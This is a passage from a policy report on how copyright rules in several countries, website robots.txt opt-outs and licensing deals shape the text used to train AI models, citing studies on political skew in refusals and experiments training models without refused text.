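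He attached the directive's two conditions. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that under the first, developers may not take text from plainly illegal sources such as pirate libraries, or get around technical protections. Under the second, owners can opt out through robots.txt or Google-Extended, Google's label for refusing AI training. Even terms of use might be enough if current crawlers can reliably understand them. Owners would use the training summaries that the AI Act requires to check whether developers have respected an opt-out, but that will be difficult because AIAL found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled.

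Opponents of AI training can also invoke the *three-step test* in international copyright treaties, which allows exceptions only in special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm its owner. The test raises some of the same questions about markets as the fourth factor of American fair use. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, finds that the test does not call for a narrower reading of the exception. He also warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional.

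Szpunar is stricter about live access, in which a chatbot fetches an article to answer a question. He thinks this can infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot gets around a paywall or a block, or if its answer follows the article's wording so closely that the reader no longer needs the original. He doubted that the dolphin summary met this test, but he rejected Google's argument that publishers implicitly agree to this use by putting articles online. If the judges agree with him, a newspaper could keep its articles out of training, but chatbots could still report the facts in them. A model would lose the newspaper's way of telling the story, including its emphasis and opinions.

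The opinion does not bind the judges, who have only begun their deliberations. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about markets in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central one is that publishers can bargain with AI companies, and he notes that no competition authority has found that they can. The objection matters for training too, because a right to refuse leads to a paid licence only if the developer needs that particular publisher. A developer that can do without a small news site will leave it out.

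### Japan and Singapore: owners can do little

Japan amended its Copyright Act in 2018. Article 30-4 lets anyone use a work, for profit or not, as long as the purpose is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or sentiments it expresses, as a person does when reading a novel. The law lists permitted uses, including data analysis, which would cover a program that counts the novel's word patterns. Copyright owners cannot opt out, but the exception does not apply to uses that would unreasonably harm their interests.

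Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs published guidance on these limits in 2024. The exception does not protect a developer that trains a model on one illustrator's pictures to produce recognisable versions of them, because the developer is partly aiming at enjoyment. A developer also may not freely copy a database that its owner sells for data analysis. In the agency's view, this can also apply to a website that blocks AI crawlers, if the block and other circumstances suggest that the owner plans to sell such a database. An owner can therefore gain some control by preparing to sell the text, which is easier for a newspaper than for a personal blogger who simply dislikes AI.

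In most cases, then, the developer decides what goes into the corpus. If a Japanese religious group's pamphlets are missing, the likely reason is that nobody digitised them or a quality filter removed them, and copyright would rarely be the cause.

Singapore's Copyright Act of 2021 has a similar exception for "computational data analysis", which expressly includes using works as examples to improve a computer program. The developer must have lawful access, so it cannot bypass a paywall. But a contract cannot override the exception, so a news site that sells subscriptions cannot forbid its subscribers to mine the articles. These rules favour publishers who already charge for access over those who want everyone to read their work but no AI company to train on it.

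The scope of Singapore's computational data analysis exception is still under discussion. The Singapore Academy of Law's *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception 2025* (2026) recommends reforms and considers the use of a work's expressive elements as a separate question. That question is close to Japan's enjoyment test, since a language model learns style as well as facts.

### India: developers must pay and owners cannot refuse

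In December 2025 a committee set up by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a compulsory licence that would let developers train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed. Owners could not refuse. Developers would pay a share of the worldwide revenue from their AI products to a new central body, at a rate set by the government. That body would distribute the money to creators through collecting societies, and authors who did not belong to one could register their works to be paid. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and asked for an exception with an opt-out instead.

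The committee put the plan out for public comment, and later versions may differ. India would have to change its copyright law to adopt the plan.

As proposed, the scheme would affect the corpus less than any other kind of payment rule. A developer would owe the same percentage whether it used one Indian newspaper or all of them, so it would save nothing by leaving text out. A fee for each work would encourage developers to drop text they thought was worth less than its price, which might often be writing in small languages. The money would still be distributed unevenly, because film and music companies already have collecting societies and many village poets do not, but the poets' work could stay in the corpus even if they were never paid.

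A weakness of the Indian proposal is that a community could not keep its text out of AI training. Some owners object to training for religious, political or cultural reasons, and payment would not resolve their objections. European law may give these owners more protection. On 19 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar gave an opinion on a Belgian law that sets up supervised negotiations between press publishers and online services. According to the CJEU's summary, *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), publishers must remain free to refuse the use of their publications or to allow it without charge. The case concerned the online use of press articles, not AI training, but the opinion supports a right to refuse that the Indian proposal would not give owners.

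### Australia: developers must ask first

Australia has no general fair use doctrine. Its law permits copying for particular purposes, such as research, criticism, news reporting and parody, and commercial AI training does not clearly fall under any of them. In 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, asked whether Australia should add a text-and-data-mining exception. Creators objected strongly, and in October 2025 the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled one out. The government asked an expert group to look at licensing instead, including paid collective licences.

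In Australia, developers need the owner's permission to use a text, which favours publishers with staff to negotiate. A licence requirement in the United States would favour them too, but American courts might let developers use text without a licence where nobody sells one. An Australian developer would have to leave out an abandoned gardening forum if its owner never answered.

In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) argues that countries with restrictive rules lose the chance to build models that understand their own culture and language, because digitising local archives becomes illegal or too risky. Meta has an obvious interest in this conclusion. The argument is also weaker for web pages than for archives, because a developer can copy an Australian news site from abroad but needs physical access to an archive to scan its papers. A licence-first law may therefore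 leave foreign models with plenty of Australian web text while preventing Australians from adding the archival material those models lack.

The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, written by European scholars about the Like Company case, similarly warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which non-European multinationals supply the AI systems. It adds that this would not settle whether creators consent or how they share the revenue.

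### The United Kingdom: no decision yet

British law has a text-and-data-mining exception, but the Intellectual Property Office's *Exceptions to copyright* (2014) describes it as covering only non-commercial research. A company training a commercial model in Britain generally needs a licence.

In December 2024 the UK government proposed a copyright exception with an opt-out, similar to the EU's rule, and more disclosure by developers. More than 11,500 people and organisations replied. Of those who used the online questionnaire, 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case, and only 3% supported the government's preferred option. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures show how strongly creators opposed the plan rather than what the public thought. Parliament then required the government to report on the question, and the government said in its March 2026 report that it no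 longer had a preferred option.

The British government was still reviewing the matter in August 2026. Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* had asked for a law requiring developers to disclose the works they use. Ministers replied that they would look at best practice on disclosure as part of a review of creators' control, announced in March. Existing law applies until the government decides, so the delay affects training in Britain in nearly the same way as Australia's refusal affects training there.

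### Training where the law is loosest

A country's copyright law applies only to copying within its borders, so a company can train a model in Japan and sell access to it in Australia without copying anything there.

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London. It dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Getty then argued that the finished model was itself an illegal copy that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court rejected this in November 2025 because the model did not store the photographs. Getty challenged that ruling in the Court of Appeal in 2026, but according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, the appeal will leave other parts of British law unsettled.

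One week after the High Court's decision, the Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics. The two courts had different evidence, since in the Munich case ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics almost word for word. The disagreement matters for training abroad because owners can sue wherever a company hosts or distributes a model that contains copies, whereas a company whose model contains none can avoid a strict law by choosing where to train. Even the Munich court's approach applies only to passages that a model has memorised, which are a small part of its training corpus.

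The EU's AI Act requires any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to respect opt-outs. According to its preamble, this duty applies wherever the model was trained, so that no company gains an advantage from lower copyright standards elsewhere. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, identifies a conflict between this attempt to regulate training outside the EU and copyright law, which governs training according to where it happens.

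The Act's wording does not resolve this. Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and a company that trained in Japan could say it had complied because EU copyright law did not apply there. The preamble contradicts that reading, but a preamble only guides interpretation and cannot create a duty by itself. However, if the company were right, the duty would have almost no effect on training abroad, which the legislators clearly wanted to address. Szpunar also discussed training outside the EU, but only as one of the hypothetical questions, so the judges may well leave it open.

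### Can one market set the corpus for everyone?

Companies sometimes follow the strictest market's rules everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more. Whether they would do so with training text depends on three quantities, each measured as a share of the developer's worldwide revenue:

- *v*, the revenue it would lose worldwide if its model were trained without the restricted text
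- *m*, the revenue it earns in the strict market
- *c*, the cost of building and running a second model

The developer will choose the cheapest of three options. Following the strict rule everywhere costs *v*, leaving the market costs *m*, and selling a restricted model there and an unrestricted one elsewhere costs *c* + *v* × *m*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the EU provides 20% of a developer's revenue and that losing the opted-out text would reduce revenue by 1% wherever the resulting model is sold (*v* = 1%). Leaving the EU would mean giving up 20% of revenue to avoid losing 1%. A second model, trained on the opted-out text and sold only outside the EU, would be worthwhile only if it cost less than 0.8% of worldwide revenue, so the developer would probably follow the European rule everywhere. If the rule removed so much text that *v* rose to 10%, a second model would be worth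 up to 8% of revenue, and developers would be far more likely to build one. Leaving is also a real possibility, since Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation.

Mild rules in large markets are therefore the most likely to spread. The EU's opt-out is one example, since few sites use it and the EU market is large. Australia's rule is less likely to spread because its market is small and, more importantly, its law doesn't make respect for copyright a condition of selling a model there. A developer can keep all the text and its Australian customers by training abroad, which costs less than any of the three choices above.

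The behaviour of developers is consistent with this but does not prove it. OpenAI, which sells its model around the world, designs its crawler to follow robots.txt, and Apertus's developers removed opted-out text for every user. But OpenAI let websites block its crawler in 2023, before the AI Act existed, and lawsuits in the United States gave it another reason to do so. Developers that follow robots.txt for all websites let owners outside Europe opt out, even where their own law may not give them that power. A Japanese blogger who blocks AI crawlers has little chance of stopping a developer under Japanese law, but an American company that follows robots.txt may still leave the blog out of its next model.

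## Which websites refuse AI crawlers and what that removes from training text

Nearly all website owners who opt out of AI training do so through robots.txt. In each of the five countries that Lawenda surveyed, that file accounted for more than 93% of opt-outs. The files are public, so researchers can count the sites that refuse. It is harder to measure what those refusals remove from a training corpus, and harder still to tell whether they change the resulting model.

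### How a refusal works

A robots.txt file sits at a fixed place on a website and can list rules for specific crawlers. An owner can shut out a crawler with two lines, one naming it and one telling it to stay away from the whole site. Owners have used this system since the 1990s. Under the standard, a crawler may treat a missing file as permission to crawl.

An owner can also ban every crawler, but that keeps out search engines too. Owners who object only to AI therefore have to list the AI crawlers by name, and one company may run several. UC San Diego's *How can visual artists protect their work from AI crawlers?* describes three kinds: those that collect training text, those that supply AI assistants and those that support AI search engines. For example, OpenAI's GPTBot collects training text, while ChatGPT-User fetches a page when somebody asks ChatGPT a question.

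A site owner who blocks GPTBot but not CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, leaves the site's text available through Common Crawl. Lawenda found that among sites that refuse AI crawlers by name, only 18% in Hungary and 53% in Poland also block CCBot, with the other three countries in between.

PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation, robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages live, because a person started the request. Anthropic says all three of its crawlers respect the file, according to the same article. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) points out that if a company trains on its users' conversations, pages fetched by the chatbot could bring in text from a site that blocked only GPTBot.

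They also cite two studies from 2025 which found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed websites' instructions. Refusal therefore seems to work against large companies that identify their crawlers, but it does nothing to stop disguised crawlers.

### The rise in refusals since 2023

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) measured how refusals grew after OpenAI let websites block GPTBot in August 2023. The researchers checked old versions of the robots.txt files of about 14,000 websites whose text appears in three widely used training corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They counted a site's text as restricted if the site completely blocked at least one of the main AI developers or web archives.

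The restricted share of text in the three corpora rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% by April 2024. Among the roughly 4,000 websites that supplied the most text, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, and among the news sites in that group it rose from 3% to nearly 45%. Longpre and colleagues predicted that corpora which respected these restrictions would contain less text from news sites, forums and social media, and more from shops and organisations' own websites.

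Websites refused well-known AI companies more often than obscure ones. Among the largest sites in C4, those that blocked OpenAI held 25.9% of the text, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic and 4.9% for Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer. Site owners block the developers they have heard of, so two developers that both obey every robots.txt file can end up with different training text.

Later counts show the same pattern on a larger scale. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites in September 2025 and found that 10.6% completely blocked GPTBot. Among the thousand most visited, the figure was 25.2%. By category, it was above 14% for entertainment and for news and politics, 9.0% for education and 4.0% for shopping. Andrews, writing for the web-scraping company Zyte, reports in *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* that by 2026 nearly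 four in ten of the world's top sites were closed to AI crawlers that obey the rules. This count may not be comparable with the academic ones.

Websites' terms of service restrict far more crawling than their robots.txt files do. Longpre and colleagues found that 45% of the text in C4 came from sites whose terms restricted crawling, but most crawlers ignore terms. If courts decide that developers must comply with them, refusals could remove several times as much text, even if no site changed its terms.

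### Which news outlets refuse

News is the kind of text where refusals are most common and where the outlets' politics differ most obviously. To compare them, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation whose staff judge the political leaning and accuracy of news sources. They checked 3,668 outlets and found that 34.2% blocked GPTBot, with very large differences between groups:

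| Outlets, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check | Share that block GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual accuracy | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual accuracy | 8.4% |
| Low factual accuracy | 3.7% |

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, used the same ratings to compare 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 that regularly publish misinformation. They checked whether the sites refused any of 63 AI agents (crawlers and similar programs). Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely blocked at least one agent, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Reputable sites named 15.5 agents on average, and misinformation sites named fewer than one.

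Between September 2023 and May 2025, the share of reputable sites that blocked an AI agent rose from 23% to nearly 60%, while the share of misinformation sites that did so rose from 4.6% to 9.2%. Reputable publishers also seem to react to news about AI companies. In July 2024, a month after reports that the AI search company Perplexity had ignored robots.txt files, 26 sites that had given its crawler partial access blocked it completely.

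Popularity explains only some of the difference. Reputable and misinformation sites that blocked AI agents were similarly popular within roughly the 10,000 most visited websites, but their patterns diverged further down the ranking. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not test other explanations, such as an outlet's size or how it makes money. How an outlet makes money probably matters a lot. A newspaper that sells subscriptions has less to sell when a chatbot gives its reporting away, whereas the owners of a site meant to persuade people may want a chatbot to repeat its claims.

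The figures may overstate the gap. Both studies depend on one organisation's judgements, mostly about English-language media. The reputable group also contained only outlets rated as centrist, moderately left or right of centre, or pro-science, so the comparison does not separate accuracy from political moderation. It cannot show whether accurate outlets with strong political views refuse AI crawlers, because they would not have counted as reputable.

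A website can also refuse a crawler without mentioning it in robots.txt, by having its server turn the crawler away. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested homepages under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. When they used the name ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused to send the page. With an older name, Anthropic-AI, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. So misinformation sites were no more open than reputable sites to requests made as ClaudeBot, even though their robots.txt files were far more permissive.

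The left-right difference also depends on how researchers classify websites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took a second measure from earlier researchers, who had matched about half a million Twitter accounts to American voter records and scored each website by whether Democrats or Republicans shared it more. Among some 15,200 websites, 18.5% of those with balanced audiences blocked GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of those shared mostly by Democrats and 7.0% of those shared mostly by Republicans. Sites in the middle still refuse more often, but the large left-right difference disappears. This sample includes many websites that aren't news outlets, which may be part of the reason.

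### What this would do to a mix of news

Take an imaginary collection of news with equal amounts of text from neutral, left-leaning and right-leaning sources, and remove every source that blocks GPTBot. The selection formula gives the new shares, first with the outlet ratings and then with the audience measure:

| Sources | Share before | Still available, by outlet rating | Share after | Still available, by audience | Share after |
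|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or balanced | 33.3% | 0.420 | 19.2% | 0.815 | 30.5% |
| Left | 33.3% | 0.804 | 36.8% | 0.927 | 34.7% |
| Right | 33.3% | 0.959 | 43.9% | 0.930 | 34.8% |

Websites' refusals of AI crawlers can look like a major or a minor political shift in training text, depending on who does the labelling. By the outlet ratings, neutral text loses more than two-fifths of its share and right-leaning text becomes the largest group. By the audience measure, the neutral share falls by less than three percentage points, and left- and right-leaning text stay level.

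The calculation also makes assumptions that real corpora don't satisfy:

- Every outlet supplies the same amount of text. If the neutral outlets that refuse are larger than those that don't, the neutral share would fall further.
- Developers obey every refusal, including for copies made before the owner refused. A developer that keeps the old copies would lose less.
- Nobody buys a licence. Some outlets block every AI company except one that pays them, so that company would still have their text.
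- Nobody republishes the articles. In practice other websites copy and quote them all the time.

A website's robots.txt file doesn't reliably show whether its publisher has a contract with an AI company. The Spanish newspaper group PRISA has a partnership with Perplexity, but FT Strategies' *Robots.txt as strategic intent* found in July 2026 that PRISA's newspaper *El País* blocks Perplexity's crawler. The partnership may cover some other kind of access.

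Starting with equal thirds is also a convenience, since outsiders don't know the real shares for commercial models. Newspapers that Media Bias/Fact Check calls neutral print letters, interviews and columns from people on both sides, so removing such a newspaper takes away some left-wing and right-wing views along with the reporting.

### Who sets the refusal

When a website refuses AI crawlers, its owner often didn't make that decision. Companies that host websites or provide software for them frequently write the robots.txt file, and most customers never change it.

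Lawenda compared robots.txt files from five countries (Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany) with the default files that platforms and hosting providers supply. These defaults accounted for 78% of opt-outs on the Czech list, 71% on the Slovak list, and between 15% and 20% in the other three countries.

Most of the Czech and Slovak refusals came from Shoptet, a company that runs software for online shops. Archived files suggest that Shoptet added its opt-out in a single update in August or September 2026. Lawenda opened a trial shop that November and found that it already refused AI training. Without Shoptet's file, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%. Accounting for the platforms that websites use removes nearly all of the difference between the Czech Republic and Germany.

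Settings that owners must switch on themselves have hardly any effect because few owners use them. Squarespace, which hosts websites, lets customers refuse AI crawlers, but only 0.19% of its working sites in the five countries do so. At most 2.1% of sites served through Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web pages, use the robots.txt file it offers for this purpose. But when platforms turned the opt-out on for shops, 60% to 95% of the shops kept it.

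Lawenda calls this *delegated consent*, because a platform gives or withholds permission for its users. When a platform refuses crawlers, some owners who would have objected are protected without doing anything, but some who would happily have contributed are excluded. If the platform's standard file contains no refusal, the site stays open, even though no one chose that.

The effect on the values represented in training text depends on which platforms change their defaults. Shoptet's users sell things, so its setting mostly removes product descriptions and delivery terms. If a company that hosts blogs or forums made the same change, it could suddenly remove the everyday arguments of a whole language community without anyone in that community having to make a decision.

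Small creators who want to refuse often don't know how. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) reports strong demand for tools like robots.txt among 182 professional artists, but serious gaps in their technical knowledge. In Lawenda's five countries, sites on a list of the world's most visited opted out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as the rest. Popular sites may find it easier to opt out, but they don't always have more resources, and some small owners may have decided to stay visible in AI search.

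Large publishers delegate too. The three reputable news sites that blocked the most AI agents in Steinacker-Olsztyn's sample each blocked exactly 54. All three are regional newspapers in Arkansas and Tennessee, and the identical totals suggest that they use the same robots.txt file.

Cloudflare could have a much larger effect than Shoptet. Relevant Audience's *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs* describes Cloudflare's plan to change its default settings on 15 September 2026. On new domains, it would block training crawlers from pages that carry advertisements. If the change works as described, it will remove text that advertising pays for, including a lot of news and entertainment. Government sites, churches, campaign groups and hobbyists often carry no advertisements, so more of their text would stay available. Surveys of robots.txt files would miss these blocks,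 because Cloudflare can block a crawler in its own network without changing the file.

Similarly, research based on Common Crawl undercounts refusals because websites that block its crawler, CCBot, rarely appear in its lists. Lawenda drew a random sample from the official register of Slovak domains and found that 4.30% of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the list taken from Common Crawl.

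### Changes in existing corpora

If refusals change the mix of text, the change should show up in corpora made from recent crawls. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for it in FineWeb, a large collection of cleaned English text from Common Crawl. Using the audience measure, they found that websites with strongly one-sided readerships, which they call hyperpartisan, supplied 27.7% of tokens in 2020 and 31.0% in 2025.

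A rough check with the selection formula suggests that refusals are large enough to explain most of this increase. If nobody refused in 2020, and by 2025 balanced sites had withdrawn 18.5% of their text and one-sided sites about 7%, the one-sided share would have risen from 27.7% to 30.4%.

That doesn't show that the refusals caused the increase, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti explicitly make no such claim. Their comparison begins three years before most of the refusals. One-sided sites may have published more, or Common Crawl may have visited them more often. A year-by-year series would be a better test. In September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, balanced and one-sided sites blocked CCBot at almost the same rate (2.6% and 3.0%), so if refusals were responsible, most of the increase should come after the summer of 2023.

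The paper's other figures are hard to reconcile with a rise from 27.7% to 31.0% in the share of text from one-sided sites. Its discussion section reports that, from before 2023 to after, the share from one-sided sites rose by 54.6% on the left and 43.5% on the right, while the share from balanced sites fell by 11.3%. If those three groups make up all the text, one-sided sites must have started with about a fifth of it, not 27.7%. The larger percentages probably come from a different count, and the change from 27.7% to 31.0% is safer to use.

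The share of FineWeb from news sources that Media Bias/Fact Check rates highly accurate fell from 0.46% to 0.26% between 2020 and 2025, a relative drop of about 43% in an already tiny part of the corpus.

"Hyperpartisan" also sounds more extreme than some of this text probably is. The researchers took five million sentences from each group and looked for pairs of words that appeared together unusually often. On the left these included "climate" with "change", "union" with "workers" and "student" with "Yale". On the right they included "Jesus" with "God", "pro" with "life" and "Donald" with "Trump". The category therefore seems to include universities and religious organisations as well as political campaigners. Someone worried that AI models ignore religious believers might even welcome a larger share for such sites.

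"Transgender" tended to appear near "people" and "rights" in the left-wing sentences and near "children" and "school" in the right-wing ones. A model learns its associations from such sentences, so changing the proportion of left-wing to right-wing sentences could change what it associates with a group of people. The researchers did not train a model to test this.

They also tested whether refusals were making training text less educational, and found no sign of it. FineWeb-Edu is a selection of educational text from FineWeb. More than 20% of its tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that sites now block Common Crawl from collecting. But the share of FineWeb that qualified for FineWeb-Edu rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

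Older copies of a website usually stay in use after its owner refuses crawlers, so the loss of training text is greatest for recent events. On those events, a model may depend more on the outlets that allow crawlers.

### Training models with and without the refused text

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) made a version of FineWeb-Edu without any page that its site's robots.txt file blocked to AI crawlers in January 2025. This removed 8% of the tokens. The sites that lost the most pages mainly covered news, science and technology, and health.

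The researchers sorted documents by topic and format and found that the overall mix barely changed. The main differences were smaller shares of news articles and of science and technology content, and a larger share of personal blogs.

They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on 100 billion tokens from each version. They trained another model after also removing 1,158 news publishers from the permitted text, to simulate a future in which the whole news industry refuses AI crawlers. Removing those publishers cut about another 4% of the tokens.

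| Test | All text | Without refused text | Also without news publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten general tests | 42.5% | 42.8% | 42.6% |
| Questions about *New York Times* articles | 28.9% | 27.5% | 27.3% |
| Choosing how a *New York Times* passage continues | 50.6% | 48.6% | 48.9% |

Models trained without the refused text showed no loss of general knowledge, but they did worse at judging facts that come from tables and lists and at rejecting false claims written to fool them. Fan and colleagues suggest that newspaper articles help a model resist such claims. On questions about changing facts and real-world politics, where news should help most, even the model trained without the news publishers' text did no worse.

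One explanation is that other websites had copied the news. Before the filtering, 0.354% of documents shared a passage of 50 words or word-pieces with a *New York Times* article, and afterwards 0.267% still did. One of the remaining documents came from a blog that had reposted an article about Google's work on quantum computing, and another was a page on the entertainment site UNILAD that quoted a billionaire's essay on conservation.

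Fan and colleagues conclude that a model trained without the refused text lacks some specific knowledge of the newspaper's stories. Their evidence is thin. The test had 1,000 questions, so a difference of 1.4 percentage points could easily be chance, and a model that guessed among the four answers would score 25%.

The medical result is somewhat stronger. The researchers took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on another 100 billion tokens, with or without text from sites in particular fields that refuse AI crawlers. Adding medical sites raised its score on questions about medical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a test of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Adding news sites made no consistent difference. But the medical sites held about ten billion tokens and the news sites only about one billion, so the amount of text may explain part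 of the contrast.

The experiment is good evidence that refusals at the level of early 2025 did little harm to a small model's general knowledge. It is weaker evidence about large models, which memorise more of their training text and could therefore lose more when a source disappears. Small models' low scores can also hide differences between them. All three scored about 32% on MMLU, a test with four possible answers to each question, where guessing would score about 25%.

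None of the tests asked a model for an opinion. Republished copies may also be a better substitute for facts than for values. Dozens of websites will repeat who won an election, but far fewer will copy a newspaper's editorials, letters page or daily choice of what deserves attention, which are the parts that most express a point of view.

The effect is also limited because news is a small category. If news makes up about 4% of a corpus, even the larger shift in the worked example, in which neutral outlets' share of news falls by 14 percentage points, would change less than 0.6% of the corpus. Political discussion is probably concentrated in that 4%, though, so the effect on political questions could be larger than this figure suggests.

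### Apertus as a full-scale example

Apertus, an open Swiss model, is a much larger example of training that respects refusals. Its developers trained versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. To apply refusals retroactively, they ranked websites by how much text each supplied, then checked the current robots.txt files of the top million English sites and the top million non-English sites. They used text from lower-ranked sites without checking for refusals.

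*Apertus* compares the result with other models available in 2025. The larger version averaged 67.5% on six tests of general language understanding, about the same as Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size (67.3%). It was well behind Llama on seven tests of factual knowledge (58.9% to 66.7%) and also did worse on questions about Switzerland (60.2% to 68.6%).

These gaps can't be attributed to the refusals, because nobody trained a second Apertus on the missing text and the models being compared differ in many other ways. The Swiss developers devoted about 40% of the corpus to languages other than English, and used a training method that discourages memorising passages word for word. They also suspect that the larger model's learning rate, which controls how strongly it adjusts to each batch of text, was too low. The smaller Apertus beat the Llama model of its size on the factual tests, by 56.9%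 to 53.2%. Apertus does show that developers can build a capable model without the refused text.

It also shows that refusals removed far less multilingual text (4%) than the developers' own filtering did. In most of the general web text for nine languages, the developers separately discarded the 5% of documents that their software rated most toxic. For the twenty languages with the most text, quality filters kept only the best-rated third, and later the best-rated tenth.

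Filters like these can also affect representation. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite earlier research showing that filters for "undesirable" content disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. A community that has never refused crawlers can therefore lose more of its text to a developer's filters than to robots.txt files.

The Apertus team shaped the model's values more directly in post-training. They wrote a charter of eleven principles, such as preventing harm and keeping humans in control, and had another AI model score possible answers on controversial subjects by how well they followed it. They also surveyed 163 Swiss residents, and on average 97.3% of those with an opinion agreed with each principle, which is not very surprising because the principles are so general. Because training on the charter came after pretraining and targeted the answers that express values, a survey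 of Apertus's opinions could not separate the effect of the charter from the effect of the missing websites.

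## Who sells text to AI companies and what the deals cover

Some websites that refuse AI crawlers would let them in for a fee. A *licensing deal* is a contract under which an AI company pays to use a body of content. It can restore a publisher's text to that company's corpus but not to any other company's.

### How many deals there are

Nobody has a complete list, because companies keep many deals private and the people who count them use different definitions. Rob Kelly, a former content-licensing executive, keeps a spreadsheet of deals that companies have announced or journalists have uncovered. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) puts his total at 91 in June 2026, including 48 deals for news, 16 for music and audio, and 12 for images and video. OpenAI had signed 24 of them, almost twice as many as Microsoft or Meta. By September he had logged 99, according to The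 Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026).

*Platforms and Publishers*, an online tracker, had listed 100 AI deals involving publishers by February 2025, covering 704 news brands, while Kelly lists only 40 for 2023 and 2024 combined. Kelly's list is therefore more useful for rough proportions than for totals, and it probably overstates the share of news deals, since publishers like to announce theirs.

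A former Meta dealmaker told Kelly that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one. That would mean at least 4,500 private deals, but the ratio is one person's guess. Some large deals do stay secret for a while. In November 2026, the media newsletter *Pay Us for Our Content* (White, 2026) linked to a report that Google had quietly agreed a €40 million deal with Mediahuis, which owns newspapers in Belgium, the Netherlands and three other countries.

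It isn't clear whether the market is still growing. Kelly thought in June that it was accelerating, but he added only eight deals by late September. *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) reports that the big agreements seem to be slowing and that one publishing executive said talks had almost stopped. Yet a British publishing report expected the number of publishers active in AI licensing to almost double in 2026, according to the Copyright Agency's *New UK report shows how publishers are licensing for AI* (2026).

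Most publishers have no deal. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) divides the market into three tiers. Well-known national and international publishers have direct contracts with AI companies. More than a dozen intermediaries, such as TollBit and Cloudflare, offer other publishers ways to charge. Local newspapers, regional broadcasters, ethnic and Indigenous media, non-English publishers and specialised outlets are "effectively absent" from the market. The research drew on more than 35 interviews and consultations, according to the Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating*.

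Many small outlets have joined schemes that might pay them one day, so "absent" is slightly too strong. ProRata, which builds AI search tools for publishers' websites, has agreements covering almost 1,500 publications, but as far as Kelly knew in September, it had not yet paid any of them.

### Countries and languages

None of these lists is broken down by language, but a rough count is possible for OpenAI because Kelly's sources name fifteen news groups that have signed with it. Ten publish mainly in English. The other five are Axel Springer in Germany, Le Monde in France, PRISA in Spain, and Folha and UOL in Brazil. German, French, Spanish and Portuguese already have plenty of text online. None of the fifteen publishes mainly in Arabic, Hindi, Indonesian or Swahili.

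OpenAI seems to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher, and Google seems to sign a few more, according to Madhav Chinnappa, a consultant who worked at Google for more than a decade. He was speaking to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford.

Buying from one publisher per country could give a model a different political slant in each language. Axel Springer owns *Bild* and *Die Welt*, which are right of centre, while *Le Monde* and PRISA's *El País* are left of centre. If OpenAI trained on these newspapers and no others, its German news text would lean right and its French and Spanish news text would lean left. But the model also learns from the open web, which may outweigh the difference.

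American deals cover a wider range of political views. Meta signed seven deals in December 2025, including one with CNN and one with Fox News (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). A company that wants its AI to answer questions for a whole country has a commercial reason to buy from both political sides, at least where both own large media companies.

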